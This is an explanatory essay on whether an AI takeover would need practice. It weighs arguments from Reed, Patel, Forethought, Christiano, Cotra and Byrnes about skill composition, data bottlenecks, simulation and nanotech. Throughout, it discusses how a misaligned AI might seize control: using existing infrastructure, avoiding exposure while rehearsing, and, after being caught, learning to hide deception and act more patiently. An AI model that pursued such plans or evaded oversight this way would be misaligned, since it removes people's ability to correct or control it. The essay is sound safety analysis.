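# Novel composite tasks and the objection that an AI takeover would need practice

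## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), pictured it as an uprising or coup, and argued that the easiest way of building very powerful AI would probably lead to one unless developers took precautions beyond the obvious ones. Some sceptics doubt that an AI system would ever want control. Others think it would fail if it tried. One of their reasons is the no-practice objection, which claims that an AI could not carry out a takeover because it could never practise one. People get good at difficult things by first doing them badly several times. Nobody can do that with a takeover, so an AI system that tried would be a beginner, however clever it was. Reed (2026) holds a version of this objection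 in *The Goodhart Singularity*.

The common reply is that AI systems already succeed at composite tasks they never practised. These tasks need several skills, used together or in sequence, and the systems' training covered the skills but not the task. If that works for ordinary jobs, it might also work for a takeover plan, meaning a course of action by which an AI would gain control that people could not reverse. The disagreement is about ability, not motive.

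### The objection step by step

Set out as an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A takeover is unlike anything an AI system meets in training.
2. An AI system cannot rehearse a takeover.
3. Attempts at hard, unrehearsed tasks fail.
4. So an attempt at takeover would fail.

The way developers find faults supports the first premise. In *The bullseye framework*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) pointed out that developers remove the faults that hurt a system at its intended job, because those are the ones they see, while faults elsewhere remain. Bobby Fischer's conspiracy theories never made him lose a game of chess, so playing chess did not correct them. A general-purpose AI should therefore be "especially flawed when doing things it was not originally meant to do", and titotal gives conquering the planet as an example.

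An AI that rehearsed a takeover in the real world would risk revealing its plan. According to titotal, any such plan would include steps that are too complex to calculate beforehand or that depend on missing information, such as guessing a person's password on the first try from a chat log. Those steps would need trial and error, which takes time, goes wrong and leaves signs that a watchful public could notice. Simulation avoids the exposure but changes the task. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that being told one has a means of overpowering one's operators is noticeably different from having built it and understanding it in detail. The book predicts a takeover, and the page is meant to warn people who trust staged safety tests, but the same difference would limit what an AI could learn from staged practice.

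The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A good illustration of it again comes from someone who fears takeover, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the book's authors. He argued in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that humans will get only one real attempt at making a superintelligent AI safe, and that such projects tend to fail even when people are careful. His example is the Mars Observer, a NASA probe that cost $813 million and left Earth in September 1992. Engineers lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Their best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on the ground had reproduced those eleven months.

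The third premise is best read as the claim that an attempt is more likely to fail the harder the task is and the less of it anyone has practised. As a rule without exceptions it would be false, since beginners sometimes succeed at hard things. One success on an unpractised task refutes that strict rule but is only weak evidence against the claim about likelihood. Challenging that claim requires knowing how often such attempts succeed, and on what kinds of task.

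### The reply in its bare form

A reader called Erich replied to titotal in the comments under *The bullseye framework*. He wrote that developers might in effect train an AI for world conquest by training it in many of the abilities a takeover would need, such as strategic planning, engineering, cybersecurity, research, running large organisations and getting people to do things. He thought that controlling humanity has a lot more in common with running a multinational company than chess has with holding true beliefs about conspiracies.

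Another commenter replied that people also train in all these abilities, yet no one is among the best at every one. Erich expected AI to differ because GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 at nearly everything. The commenter compared this to a child growing from ten to twenty, who improves at everything but still specialises as an adult. Their views were closer by the end. The commenter agreed that an unspecialised AI might overtake even the most specialised humans, but based the case on rival AI systems, which would also be specialists, and neither was still discussing lack of practice.

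Erich's comment challenges the first premise as much as the third. A takeover as a whole may be unlike anything in training even if its parts are familiar. Rejecting the third premise on this basis also requires the claim that a system is capable of composition, which means combining skills it has already learned to do a whole task it hasn't practised.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) gives a compact definition of the simplest case. Let *H* be the set of basic skills, each a function that turns an input into an output. A composite task of *T* steps is then a chain in which each step works on the result of the one before:

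f(x) = f_T( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

With |*H*| skills and *T* steps, there are |*H*|^*T* possible chains. Ten skills and six steps make a million different tasks, and no developer could train a model on each from scratch. A system that does well across a large, unplanned sample of them must be combining what it knows. Real tasks are often less orderly than a chain. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, includes problems that can't be solved by applying each skill in turn, so the solver has to merge the skills.

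### How training works and what makes an agent

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text. At each position, the training program takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the actual next token, computes a penalty of −log *p*, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that penalty. The penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the token a probability of one in two, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The model learns a good deal of grammar and arithmetic without anyone writing in the rules, because they help it predict the next token.

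In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a human judge scores them, and training adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. This is close to practice in the everyday sense. It requires an environment, meaning a task, the tools for doing it and a way of marking the result. Reed, drawing on an account by Mechanize, a company that supplies environments, says each one takes a single engineer a week to build and is meant to fix a single failure seen in a leading model. What a model has practised therefore depends heavily on which environments people thought worth building. A model has higher sample efficiency if it needs less practice to reach a given level of skill.

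A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model can still improve within a session from what it reads and observes, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown three dates converted into an invented format will usually convert a fourth date the same way. The improvement is lost when the session ends unless something stores a record of it.

On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Suppose a household asks an agent to find a cheaper electricity supplier. The model writes a request to open a web page. The harness opens the page and adds its contents to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the job is done or the harness stops it. If a page fails to load, the agent can try another. An agent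 can therefore learn during the attempt some of what a person would learn in rehearsal, provided that its early mistakes do little to set it back.

### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Much of the evidence for the reply comes from tests that researchers describe as zero-shot, which can mean that the model had no training on the task, that the prompt held no worked examples, or that the model had made no earlier attempt. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that his phrase "one shot" confuses people in machine learning, where one-shot learning means getting a task right after seeing one example. Yudkowsky means a project with a single try. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) ties the phrase "first critical try" to the first moment at which AI systems could disempower all humans if they tried. The "try" in that phrase is made by the people who build the systems.

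A kitchen task keeps the three meanings apart. A restaurant wants its recipes rewritten for seven diners instead of four.

| What happens | No training on the task | No examples in the prompt | No earlier attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training included thousands of rescaled recipes, and the cook simply asks | No | Yes | Yes |
| The cook invented a new card layout this morning and pastes in two finished cards | Yes | No | Yes |
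| The cook describes the new layout in words, rejects the first card and asks again | Yes | Yes | No |
| The cook describes the new layout in words and uses the first card | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Worked examples in the prompt hardly matter for a takeover. The objection is about training and earlier attempts, so a good score without examples in the prompt is weak evidence against it if the model had practised the same task a thousand times. Researchers check for this with held-out tasks, which they deliberately keep out of the training data. But a held-out task can still be nearly the same as one the model trained on, as the new recipe card is.

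Whether an attempt counts as the first also depends on where it begins and ends. In Yudkowsky's example, the founders of a shoe company can make a bad shoe and then a better one, but they get only one attempt at the company. Likewise, an agent's first attempt at a long job can include a hundred small retries. First-attempt reliability is the chance that the agent completes the whole job without starting over. An unrecoverable error is a mistake that ends the attempt because nobody can repair it in time.

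### Three kinds of novelty

The word "new" has to be used just as carefully. Suppose a small charity that runs reading classes in Dublin decides to move to Lisbon and asks an AI agent to handle the move.

Much of the work combines known skills in a new way. The agent can end a lease, prepare accounts, write to donors and advertise for staff, though it has never done all of these as one job. The difficulty is coordinating them, because the old bank account has to stay open until the donors have moved their payments, and the lease cannot end until there is somewhere else to keep the books.

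Other parts call for a known skill in a new setting. For example, an agent that has kept accounts only under Irish rules might have to keep them under Portuguese rules, in another language, for officials who may want a paper original. Its bookkeeping skills still apply, but a habit that was right under Irish rules can produce an entry that looks correct but breaks Portuguese ones.

There are also skills and facts that nobody has. For example, Irish donors may not know whether they will go on paying for classes in Portugal until the letter arrives. More reading will not settle the question, so the charity has to ask them or run a trial and count the results. As titotal stresses, even a large amount of data does not help if it is the wrong kind. A few webcam frames of a falling apple do not reveal that masses attract each other, however intelligent the viewer is.

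Academic classifications are similar to this one but not the same. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) starts from Margaret Boden's division of creativity into combinatorial, exploratory and transformational. *Universe of Thoughts* (Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani, 2025) defines these as joining ideas from different domains, searching for new solutions inside an existing set of concepts, and changing the rules that define the set. Moving to Lisbon doesn't fit neatly into any of the three, because a new setting can change the surroundings without changing the ideas or the method.

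Early results suggest that the distinctions matter. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning to write simulations of bouncing objects passed 60–70% of tests on several pairings of features that had not appeared together in its training, such as a moving box with gravity. It stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) tested a change of setting and found only modest gains when a model trained on problems in formal notation was given them in everyday language. Success with new combinations is therefore poor evidence about how a model would handle the other parts of a task like the charity's move, and a takeover plan would surely contain all three kinds of novelty.

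### Where the two sides part

Four points remain in dispute. The first is whether models combine skills in ways that their training did not already contain, or whether the apparently new combinations are close copies of something in a very large body of text. The reply fails if models do not combine skills in new ways. The second is how much of a skill survives when the tools, rules and surroundings change.

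First-attempt reliability is a separate matter. A system may be able to do every part of a job and still rarely finish it, because small chances of failure add up over a long plan. How fast they add up depends on how many errors the system cannot recover from.

The last point is that people facing a takeover would study the agent's plan and try to defeat it, whereas the charity's donors might drift away but would not work against it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the difficulty of single-attempt projects would also make the AI's attempt fail. Another commenter replied that both sides in a war have only one attempt and one of them still wins, since it need only "botch it less than the other side". On that view, an AI's inexperience matters only relative to that of its opponents. But titotal expects weaker AI systems to strike too early and lose, which would give the defenders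 some practice before a stronger one tried.

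## The case that competence comes only with practice

Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, asked whether a rogue AI plotting against humanity would succeed on its first try, when even geniuses generally do not. He thought that people who fear a takeover predict it by deduction and imagine that an AI would win in much the same way. He added that past empires conquered less through raw intelligence than through science, technology and wealth built up over a long time, and that a new AI would start without that advantage.

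A chess professional usually beats a stranger the first time they meet because the professional has already played thousands of games, and only the opponent is new. That win is therefore weak evidence that a takeover could succeed on the first try, since nobody has comparable practice at takeovers.

Crawford's question makes success on a first try look unlikely but doesn't rule it out. One reader accepted that an AI might fail but doubted that this would protect anyone for long, because developers would treat the failed plot as a fault, patch it and carry on until they built a system that succeeded. If each of twenty independent attempts had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. The attempts would hardly be independent, though, because defenders could learn from each one.

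### Skill follows practice

Reed makes the fullest argument for the objection. He co-hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and, according to Lawfare, previously worked at GovAI, a research organisation, and at the UK's AI Security Institute. He mainly argues against the forecast of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one once they can do AI research by themselves. The forecast is that within a year or so of that point, a system inside a data centre will be better than the best humans at everything. Reed expects the process to produce a system that does well on its developers' tests and poorly at most things outside the laboratory. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

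Reed starts by claiming that skill needs practice. He argues that if AI systems drew on a single general ability, their skills should improve together, but progress has been very uneven. His example is an AI that could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but was nowhere near able to practise law and consistently lost at tic-tac-toe. He thinks the unevenness mostly reflects what was in the training data. He quotes Zhengdong Wang, who recalls that each larger model used to come with a set of new abilities, whereas developers now have to work for each one. Mechanize's training environments, which take one engineer-week to build for each observed failure, fit that description.

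Reed allows that reinforcement learning may carry over to new tasks better than this suggests. But he argues that AI companies have relied on it for well over a year and would have shown this by now if it were true. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the research group Forethought disputes the conclusion Reed draws, but also judges that skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over only to a fairly limited extent.

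A pattern of this kind makes success without practice less likely, though it can't show that practice is necessary. It means that a model probably performs worse on a task it has never practised than its scores on practised tasks suggest.

### Text about a task and records of doing it

AI companies could respond by giving their models more practice, but Reed argues that they lack the data for most tasks. The internet has plenty of writing about business, politics and war, but most of it is description, commentary or advice, and leaves out the steps people took to do the work. Computer code is the main exception, because a published program is the work itself. Reed says there is no equivalent of GitHub, the website where programmers share their code, for winning a knife fight, negotiating with the Houthis or raising a company's second large round of investment.

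To show how much this matters, he asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching today's level would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks developers are in roughly that position with most other kinds of task.

Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it. Reed attributes this to training that rewarded advice that looks good rather than strategies that win. He compares it to training AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead of games. Even a model that could predict every word of Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would not know from that how to become president.

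The contrast is a matter of degree. Good advice improves a beginner's play a little, and some texts, such as court transcripts and published letters, are themselves records of people persuading each other. Reed's argument is therefore a reason to think success without practice is less likely, but how much less varies across the parts of a takeover plan. The argument is weakest for work done through software, because he agrees that models have learned from real records of that work. It is stronger for managing an organisation or winning over a particular official, where people rarely write down much of what they know. A commenter on willdepue's Substack, who talks to companies trying to adopt Claude, reported that these companies can hardly describe their own workflows.

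### How much practice a model needs

Another possible answer is that future models will need far less data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, estimated how much more data models use than people do. He assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and 200 trillion is a million times. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the previous sixteen years of physical experience count as practice, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars.

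Patel considers the objection that billions of years of evolution gave people a head start. By his count, the human genome holds about three gigabytes, only 1–2% of which codes for proteins, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to store anything like a trained model. He thinks evolution produced a good way of learning, and that most learning still happens within a lifetime. Counting what people see and feel would raise the amount of data they learn from to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but blind and deaf people take in much less of this sensory data and are just as intelligent.

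Larger models learn more from the same amount of data, so developers might try to close the gap by making models bigger. Patel tests this with a formula from the Chinchilla paper, in which DeepMind researchers measured how a language model's error depends on its size and its training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the model's average penalty per token, *N* is its number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The researchers estimated the other values from experiments, and *E* is error that no amount of size or data removes. When developers split their computing budget between size and data in the most efficient way, the size term equals β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. It could reach the same total error with a data term that was 1 + β/α times as large, which means that it would need less data by a factor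 of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the paper's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. He puts the human advantage at between thousands and millions of times, so size alone cannot close the gap.

A reader of Patel's essay objected that the formula measures next-token prediction, which people do much worse than models. The reader suggested comparing how much material people and models need to learn a new language, and thought models might do better when they learn it within a session. Another reader said a small fall in error might take a model past a threshold beyond which it learns new skills much faster. Learning within a session, called in-context learning, could replace some rehearsal. Forethought agrees that it takes much less data than training, but considers it less flexible than human learning and unable to work over similarly long periods.

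Patel concludes that AI has improved mainly because developers have added more and better data. For each skill, at least hundreds of human experts write examples and marking schemes, and the model may then attempt a single task hundreds or thousands of times. Data companies advertise for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, for example. The human examples are necessary because reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes finds the right answer. Patel also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that openly available models are only four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a public model's answers and train on them, but they can't see its design or the details of its training. He takes the short delay as a sign that data matters most.

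Patel concedes that AI companies can do very well even if their models don't learn as well as people do. They can train models on the common tasks of software engineers, analysts and accountants, and spread the cost over billions of sessions. A model can learn from every public program on GitHub, far more code than a person could read in a career. Patel expects models to have more trouble in jobs, such as software engineering, that regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote.

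Patel's figures show that competence is expensive for AI, but they don't show that AI can't attain it. They suggest that success is less likely on the parts of a takeover plan that no developer had a reason to train for, but they are only weak evidence about the parts that are also ordinary office work.

Reed doubts that the industry has made large gains in sample efficiency, and cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the apparent gains to better data. He also argues that sample efficiency is irrelevant for most tasks, because a model that learns a thousand times more from each example still learns nothing if it has no examples.

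The argument from zero data would rule out unpractised success if "relevant data" meant only records of the same task, but related tasks also provide relevant data. Someone driving a lorry for the first time will be much safer if they have driven a car for years. Reed gives good reasons to think that related experience often helps AI systems less than people expect, but he doesn't show that it gives no help at all, as his argument requires.

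A similar disagreement followed a post by the LessWrong user bturtel, who argued that AI can learn what people already know from human data, but needs exploration and real-world results to learn anything fundamentally new. A commenter replied that some minds get more out of the same data than others, and that existing data very probably contains patterns that nobody has found. The commenter expected AI to get at least somewhat beyond human knowledge in every field before it needed new data. That would help an AI more with discovering how something works than with predicting what a particular person will do tomorrow.

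### Why simulation may not be enough

An AI company could try to create the missing practice in simulation. Reed doubts, first, that a system cut off from the real task could tell whether it was improving. His example is SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept, so a model can raise its score without producing more work that people would use. Reed asks how a future Claude could know from a simulated test score alone that it had made its successor better at winning the presidency.

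The repairs that maintainers would accept show that a flawed test still provides some information. The problem is worse for a task that nobody has completed, because there are no real results to check the test against. This makes simulated practice less reliable, but not useless.

Reed calls his other doubt more fundamental and more speculative. It comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek and, as Reed acknowledges, from Ludwig von Mises before him. People reveal what they want by what they buy, accept and refuse, and nobody can collect that information before they act. Reed suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator could not generate it.

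He illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game about rival space empires that takes around twelve hours to play. He plays rarely, so he has weeks to plan each game, and he spends them reading strategy discussions and working out his turns for every round. About five minutes into the game, his predictions are almost worthless.

Reed extends his argument to misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that its developers did not intend. He imagines a system that improves itself in a data centre for a year and then breaks out. He expects it to fare as he does by the second round of Twilight Imperium, with its fleets destroyed, its resources gone and its intended allies conquering its home system. A caption calls this his "optimistic" forecast for the "modal", or most common, experience of such systems. He is therefore predicting that most of them would fail, while allowing that some could succeed.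 His example also allows for success, since somebody wins every game, even when all the players are beginners.

The system might also learn as it went along. Reed considers whether automated researchers could invent a method of continual learning (learning that goes on after training) so good that an AI would need very little preparation. He doubts that they could recognise the best method without comparing the candidates on a varied set of real problems, like the one that shaped human learning during evolution. This too is only a reason to expect difficulty, because a method can be good enough without being perfect.

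### Replies to Reed

Forethought's article is the most detailed published answer to Reed's line of argument, though it does not name him. Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered both games. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people use it to study string theory. Forethought therefore expects that a learning method developed inside a data centre would work outside it.

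AI companies could also check this as they went, by developing a method on some digital tasks, trying it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, accounting software and badly designed government computer systems, and changing it until it worked on those too. Forethought argues that a method that could cope with such large differences would probably cope with real jobs as well. This is a good answer to Reed's doubt about comparing learning methods, because the comparison needs varied problems with checkable results, and many digital problems already fit that description.

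Forethought still expects AI to need practice, or at least records of other people's. It suggests that a thousand people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. For jobs specific to one organisation, an AI would have to follow the person who does the work, as an apprentice does. Nobody has carried out an AI takeover, so there is nobody to record or follow. Forethought's answer therefore suggests that AI could soon learn the parts of a takeover plan that resemble existing jobs, but it doesn't show how an AI would become good at the whole plan before trying it.

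Forethought also describes a problem that resembles Reed's. AI systems understand current research methods well partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them. No such material will exist for a method that AI has just invented, so an AI may be worse at using its own inventions than methods it learned from people. Forethought thinks AI can overcome this by generating practice material, though this would take some resources. It would be surprised if such problems made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. A reader of Forethought's article was less sure, and suggested that good judgement about research might require learning roughly as efficiently as a human does.

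Reed restated his case in an interview for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer that contrasts his views with those of Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Reed argues that AI research itself depends on many skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and making chips. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings to begin with, and their first attempt to use them would fail. Enough small delays of this kind could add several years to the process.

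Davidson expects companies to overcome the shortage because they have so much to gain. "The market economy will find a way," he told Transformer. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training environments, said money can help only so fast because some of his company's tasks must be designed by experts in attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire. He warned that anyone who tries to expand too quickly will "just produce slop".

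According to Transformer, the two sides disagree more about when AI will transform the world than about whether it will. Some expect it within months of AI taking over its own research, while others think it might take five years, twenty or longer. That weakens Reed's essay as support for the no-practice objection. He expects AI to gain the missing experience by working throughout the economy, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. An AI that had spent years negotiating contracts and managing staff would no longer be a beginner at either. If Reed is right, lack of practice protects people best against an AI that has had little contact with the world, and that protection weakens as companies give AI more kinds of work.

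One commenter on Reed's essay raised grokking, a sudden improvement in how well a model handles unfamiliar cases after long training, and argued that general ability might arrive in a jump instead of growing steadily with data. The same commenter thought that industries where AI is easy to introduce might readily supply enough practice. Another commenter agreed with Reed and applied the point to the aftermath of a takeover, arguing that an AI that had wiped out humanity would face a situation so new that almost nothing in its training would help. Because a takeover plan has to secure lasting control, the AI would still face this difficulty after a successful first strike.

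### Inventions that need experiments

A narrower argument concerns technology that does not exist yet. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligent AI with internet access could get nanobots built (microscopic machines that copy themselves) and use them to stop depending on people. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that this would require a long series of experiments in first-rate laboratories, which people currently run. Nobody yet knows how the parts of such a machine would behave together, so the designer would have to build prototypes, find out how they failed and try again.

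Physicists know the underlying laws very well, but exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. A full description of *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction needs *K*^(3*N*) numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons in total, so even a coarse grid of ten points in each direction requires 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Approximate methods need far less computing, but their errors can be larger than the energy differences a designer needs to know.

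Yudkowsky replied under the post that people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, a much weaker AI than the one he had in mind, later learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins. He added that a designer could choose the few molecules whose behaviour is easiest to predict. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that such a problem can look harder than it is. But it learned from a large database of protein shapes that experimenters had already measured, and no such database exists for the parts of nanobots.

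The argument nearly rules out using present knowledge to build nanobots that work on the first attempt. It doesn't rule out an AI learning to build them through experiments, and the post claims only that people could delay this step, perhaps by years. More automated factories and better robots would shorten the delay. A takeover also wouldn't have to involve nanobots, since the post accepts that an AI might gain control by using people against each other.

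The post also considers new inventions that do work the first time. An experienced engineer has a good chance of getting a new circuit board right at the first attempt, because other people have already tested the chips and know how they behave when used as intended. Nanotechnology has no such stock of reliable parts. A takeover plan is more like a circuit board than a nanobot to the extent that an AI could assemble it from skills it has already tested elsewhere.

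## The case that known skills can be combined without practice

Like the engineer who trusts tested chips to work in a new circuit board, people who think an AI could manage a takeover without practice rely on the skills it already has. Their composition argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary work uses every skill that a takeover plan needs.
2. AI models learn the skills that ordinary work uses.
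3. Models can combine skills they have learned to do a whole task they have never practised.
4. So a model could carry out a takeover plan without having practised one.

The argument removes lack of practice as a reason to expect a takeover to fail, but it doesn't show that success is likely. A model with all the skills could still make an unrecoverable error or lose to a stronger opponent.

Experiments can test whether models have ordinary skills and whether they can combine them. Researchers can score a model on bookkeeping and on programming, then give it held-out tasks that need both. Skill-Mix, for example, requires models to show several language skills in one short text. Such tests produce the success rates needed to support a claim about likelihood.

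No benchmark tests the claim that ordinary work uses every skill a takeover plan needs. People can judge it only by describing a plan and asking what each step would require. The claim could be wrong because skills with the same name may differ in difficulty. For example, a sales agent persuades customers who already want to buy something, which is easier than persuading an official who has been warned about the agent. There may also be skills that only the whole plan requires, such as keeping a secret project on course for months while people look for it. The model might pick up a minor missing skill along the way, but if the missing skill decides the outcome, being good at everything else would not help much.

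### Short tasks and long aims

Takeover plans take longer than most AI training tasks. Developers prefer tasks they can score quickly, and they would have to wait years to score a plan that takes years to carry out. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, addressed this in 2022 in a reply to the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. Barak and Edelman had argued that people with short-term AI tools could compete with an AI that planned for the long term.

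Christiano imagined an AI that writes software for a business. It learns how to write code, how servers work and how users behave from quick feedback and experiments, but it understands the business as a whole no better than a person does, and perhaps worse. He argued that if such an AI came to have long-term aims, it would use its short-term skills to pursue them. It could be dangerous even if it were superhuman only at the individual steps and ordinary at planning.

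A reader asked how an AI could gain a practical understanding of long-term planning from training on short time scales. Christiano answered that language models are trained to predict the next word, yet have "a reasonable understanding of the long-term dynamics of the world". He expected this understanding to keep improving even if the training tasks did not get longer.

The reader also doubted that one system would learn about code, servers and users together, since these subjects are so different, and expected sets of specialised models to win in practice. Barak likewise described a company in which separate AIs propose, write, test and release a feature, each with its own measure of success. Christiano agreed that companies would divide up much of the work. But he pointed out that employers give a single person jobs that involve all three subjects, because the work can't be split cleanly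 between them. He added that language models already mixed these kinds of knowledge, and he thought that specialised AIs would have to train together to work well as a team. If he is right, companies have commercial reasons to build systems that combine skills, whether in one model or in several.

Christiano's answer is good evidence that a model can learn about long-term matters from short tasks, but weaker evidence that it could act on what it knows. Reed's example of the card game Dominion, which Claude explains better than it plays, shows that a model can understand something much better than it can do it.

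Christiano's comments on chief executives support both sides. He attributed much of their performance to "huge amounts of real-world experience", but also noted that their skills transfer from one company to another. An executive who moves to a new firm has never practised running that firm, but has usually run something like it. This is evidence that people can succeed at a new whole task when they have done similar whole tasks, but weaker evidence that they can when they have only done the parts. Christiano shared some of Barak and Edelman's scepticism about an AI outwitting humanity in a game of "3 dimensional chess". He put the risk of AI takeover at 10–20%, depending on how it is measured.

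### Varied training and general skill

Cotra describes how training on many tasks could produce skills that work outside them. In her scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research at a computer. Alex receives an image of the screen and responds with keystrokes. It first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at the computer. Magma then uses reinforcement learning to train it on a wide range of tasks, including mathematical puzzles, poker, programming and business advice.

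Cotra argues that training a model to predict many kinds of text very accurately pushes it to learn deeper principles, such as how cause and effect work and how people tend to think. Those principles also apply to situations outside the training data. A model that only had to predict wedding announcements in the *New York Times* could memorise them, and rough statistics about language might be enough for a model that only had to be fairly good at predicting many kinds of text. Neither method is enough for high accuracy on many kinds of text, because there is too much to memorise and the statistics are too crude. By contrast, Cotra thinks that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned the video games Dota and StarCraft, arguably memorised large numbers of specific moves.

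Planning develops in a similar way. Magma wants a scientist that can find unexpected solutions to open-ended problems, so its engineers train Alex on tasks that reward long-range planning. Alex learns to make plans "even in novel situations very different from ones seen in training". It could use this skill in a takeover without having been trained for one.

The scenario can't count as evidence that this would work, because Cotra stipulates that copies of Alex could together defeat all of humanity if they tried, and asks what would follow. Her account of prediction is more useful because researchers can test it. If it is right, models trained on more varied tasks should do better on held-out tasks, including tasks unlike any in their training.

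Cotra also considered the scenario very unlikely in its exact form. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and systems with years of experience from the work of earlier versions. Such systems would have practised many parts of a takeover plan in the real world. Even Alex gets some of this experience, since Magma keeps training it on the results of its work after release. The composition argument would then have to account for fewer unpractised tasks, but it would also give less support to the claim that a takeover could succeed without practice.

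Failed attempts could serve as practice. Cotra expects that if people stopped Alex from seizing control, a company taking only basic precautions would penalise the behaviour in training. She thinks this would probably make Alex more patient and its behaviour harder to understand. Christiano described a similar problem with smaller deceptions, where a model punished for each deception people discover may learn to avoid only the kinds they discover. Both accounts weaken the premise that an AI cannot rehearse a takeover, but only for attempts small enough for people to survive and correct. A company that took the warning seriously could stop using the model instead of retraining it.

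### What an AI would have to find out

Steven Byrnes (2025) argued in *Foom & Doom 1* that general intelligence is mainly the ability to work out things one does not already know. A very capable AI that had never come across cryptocurrency might be unable to answer a question about it at first, but after a day of reading and experimenting with the code, it would understand the subject better than any human expert. People do something similar on a smaller scale when they learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours.

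Byrnes does not expect language models to become this capable, however much developers add to them. He thinks their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, which limits them roughly to what people already know. He expects the dangerous systems to learn by a different method, closer to the brain's. He thinks the AI systems of 2025 could do narrow parts of founding a company, but needed people to assign the tasks and keep the project on track. His argument therefore supports the idea that some future AI could succeed without rehearsal, but it counts against the premise that language models can combine their skills to complete a long project.

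A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that many predictions of takeover assume that a superintelligent AI would find logistics easy. Otherwise, the commenter said, the AI would need time to acquire hardware and supplies, which would give people more chances to stop it. Byrnes restated the position as saying that a fast-learning AI "will not magically know things" that it had no way to find out, including how to build nanotechnology. He accepted that point but denied that it would make a takeover slow. He argued that an AI could rely on existing technology and people, so a takeover did not require "zero-shot designs of nanotech", meaning designs that work on the first attempt.

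Byrnes answers the argument in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* by removing the invention from the plan. That leaves the composition argument, in which the parts are familiar and only the combination is new.

The commenter answered that existing technology also causes delays, because it depends on industries that people run. An AI that disrupted society enough to disempower people would also cut off its own electricity and spare parts. The commenter estimated that inventing something to remove this dependence would take at least a year of real experiments. AlphaZero could learn quickly because the rules of the game determined exactly who had won and it could lose without consequence, but in most fields failed experiments are expensive. The commenter thought the hardest part would be automating enough of the economy that human workers no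 longer mattered, and expected this to take months or years rather than days or weeks.

Byrnes replied that much existing equipment would last for decades, and that an AI could use it while learning to make more. He also thought an AI could manage with a much simpler chip industry than today's, which companies have designed for low cost rather than simplicity. For example, one way of printing chips gives finer detail than the leading method and needs much simpler machines, but it is too slow to be profitable. An AI that didn't need a profit could build millions of the machines. The commenter still thought that power supplies would fail first, within weeks.

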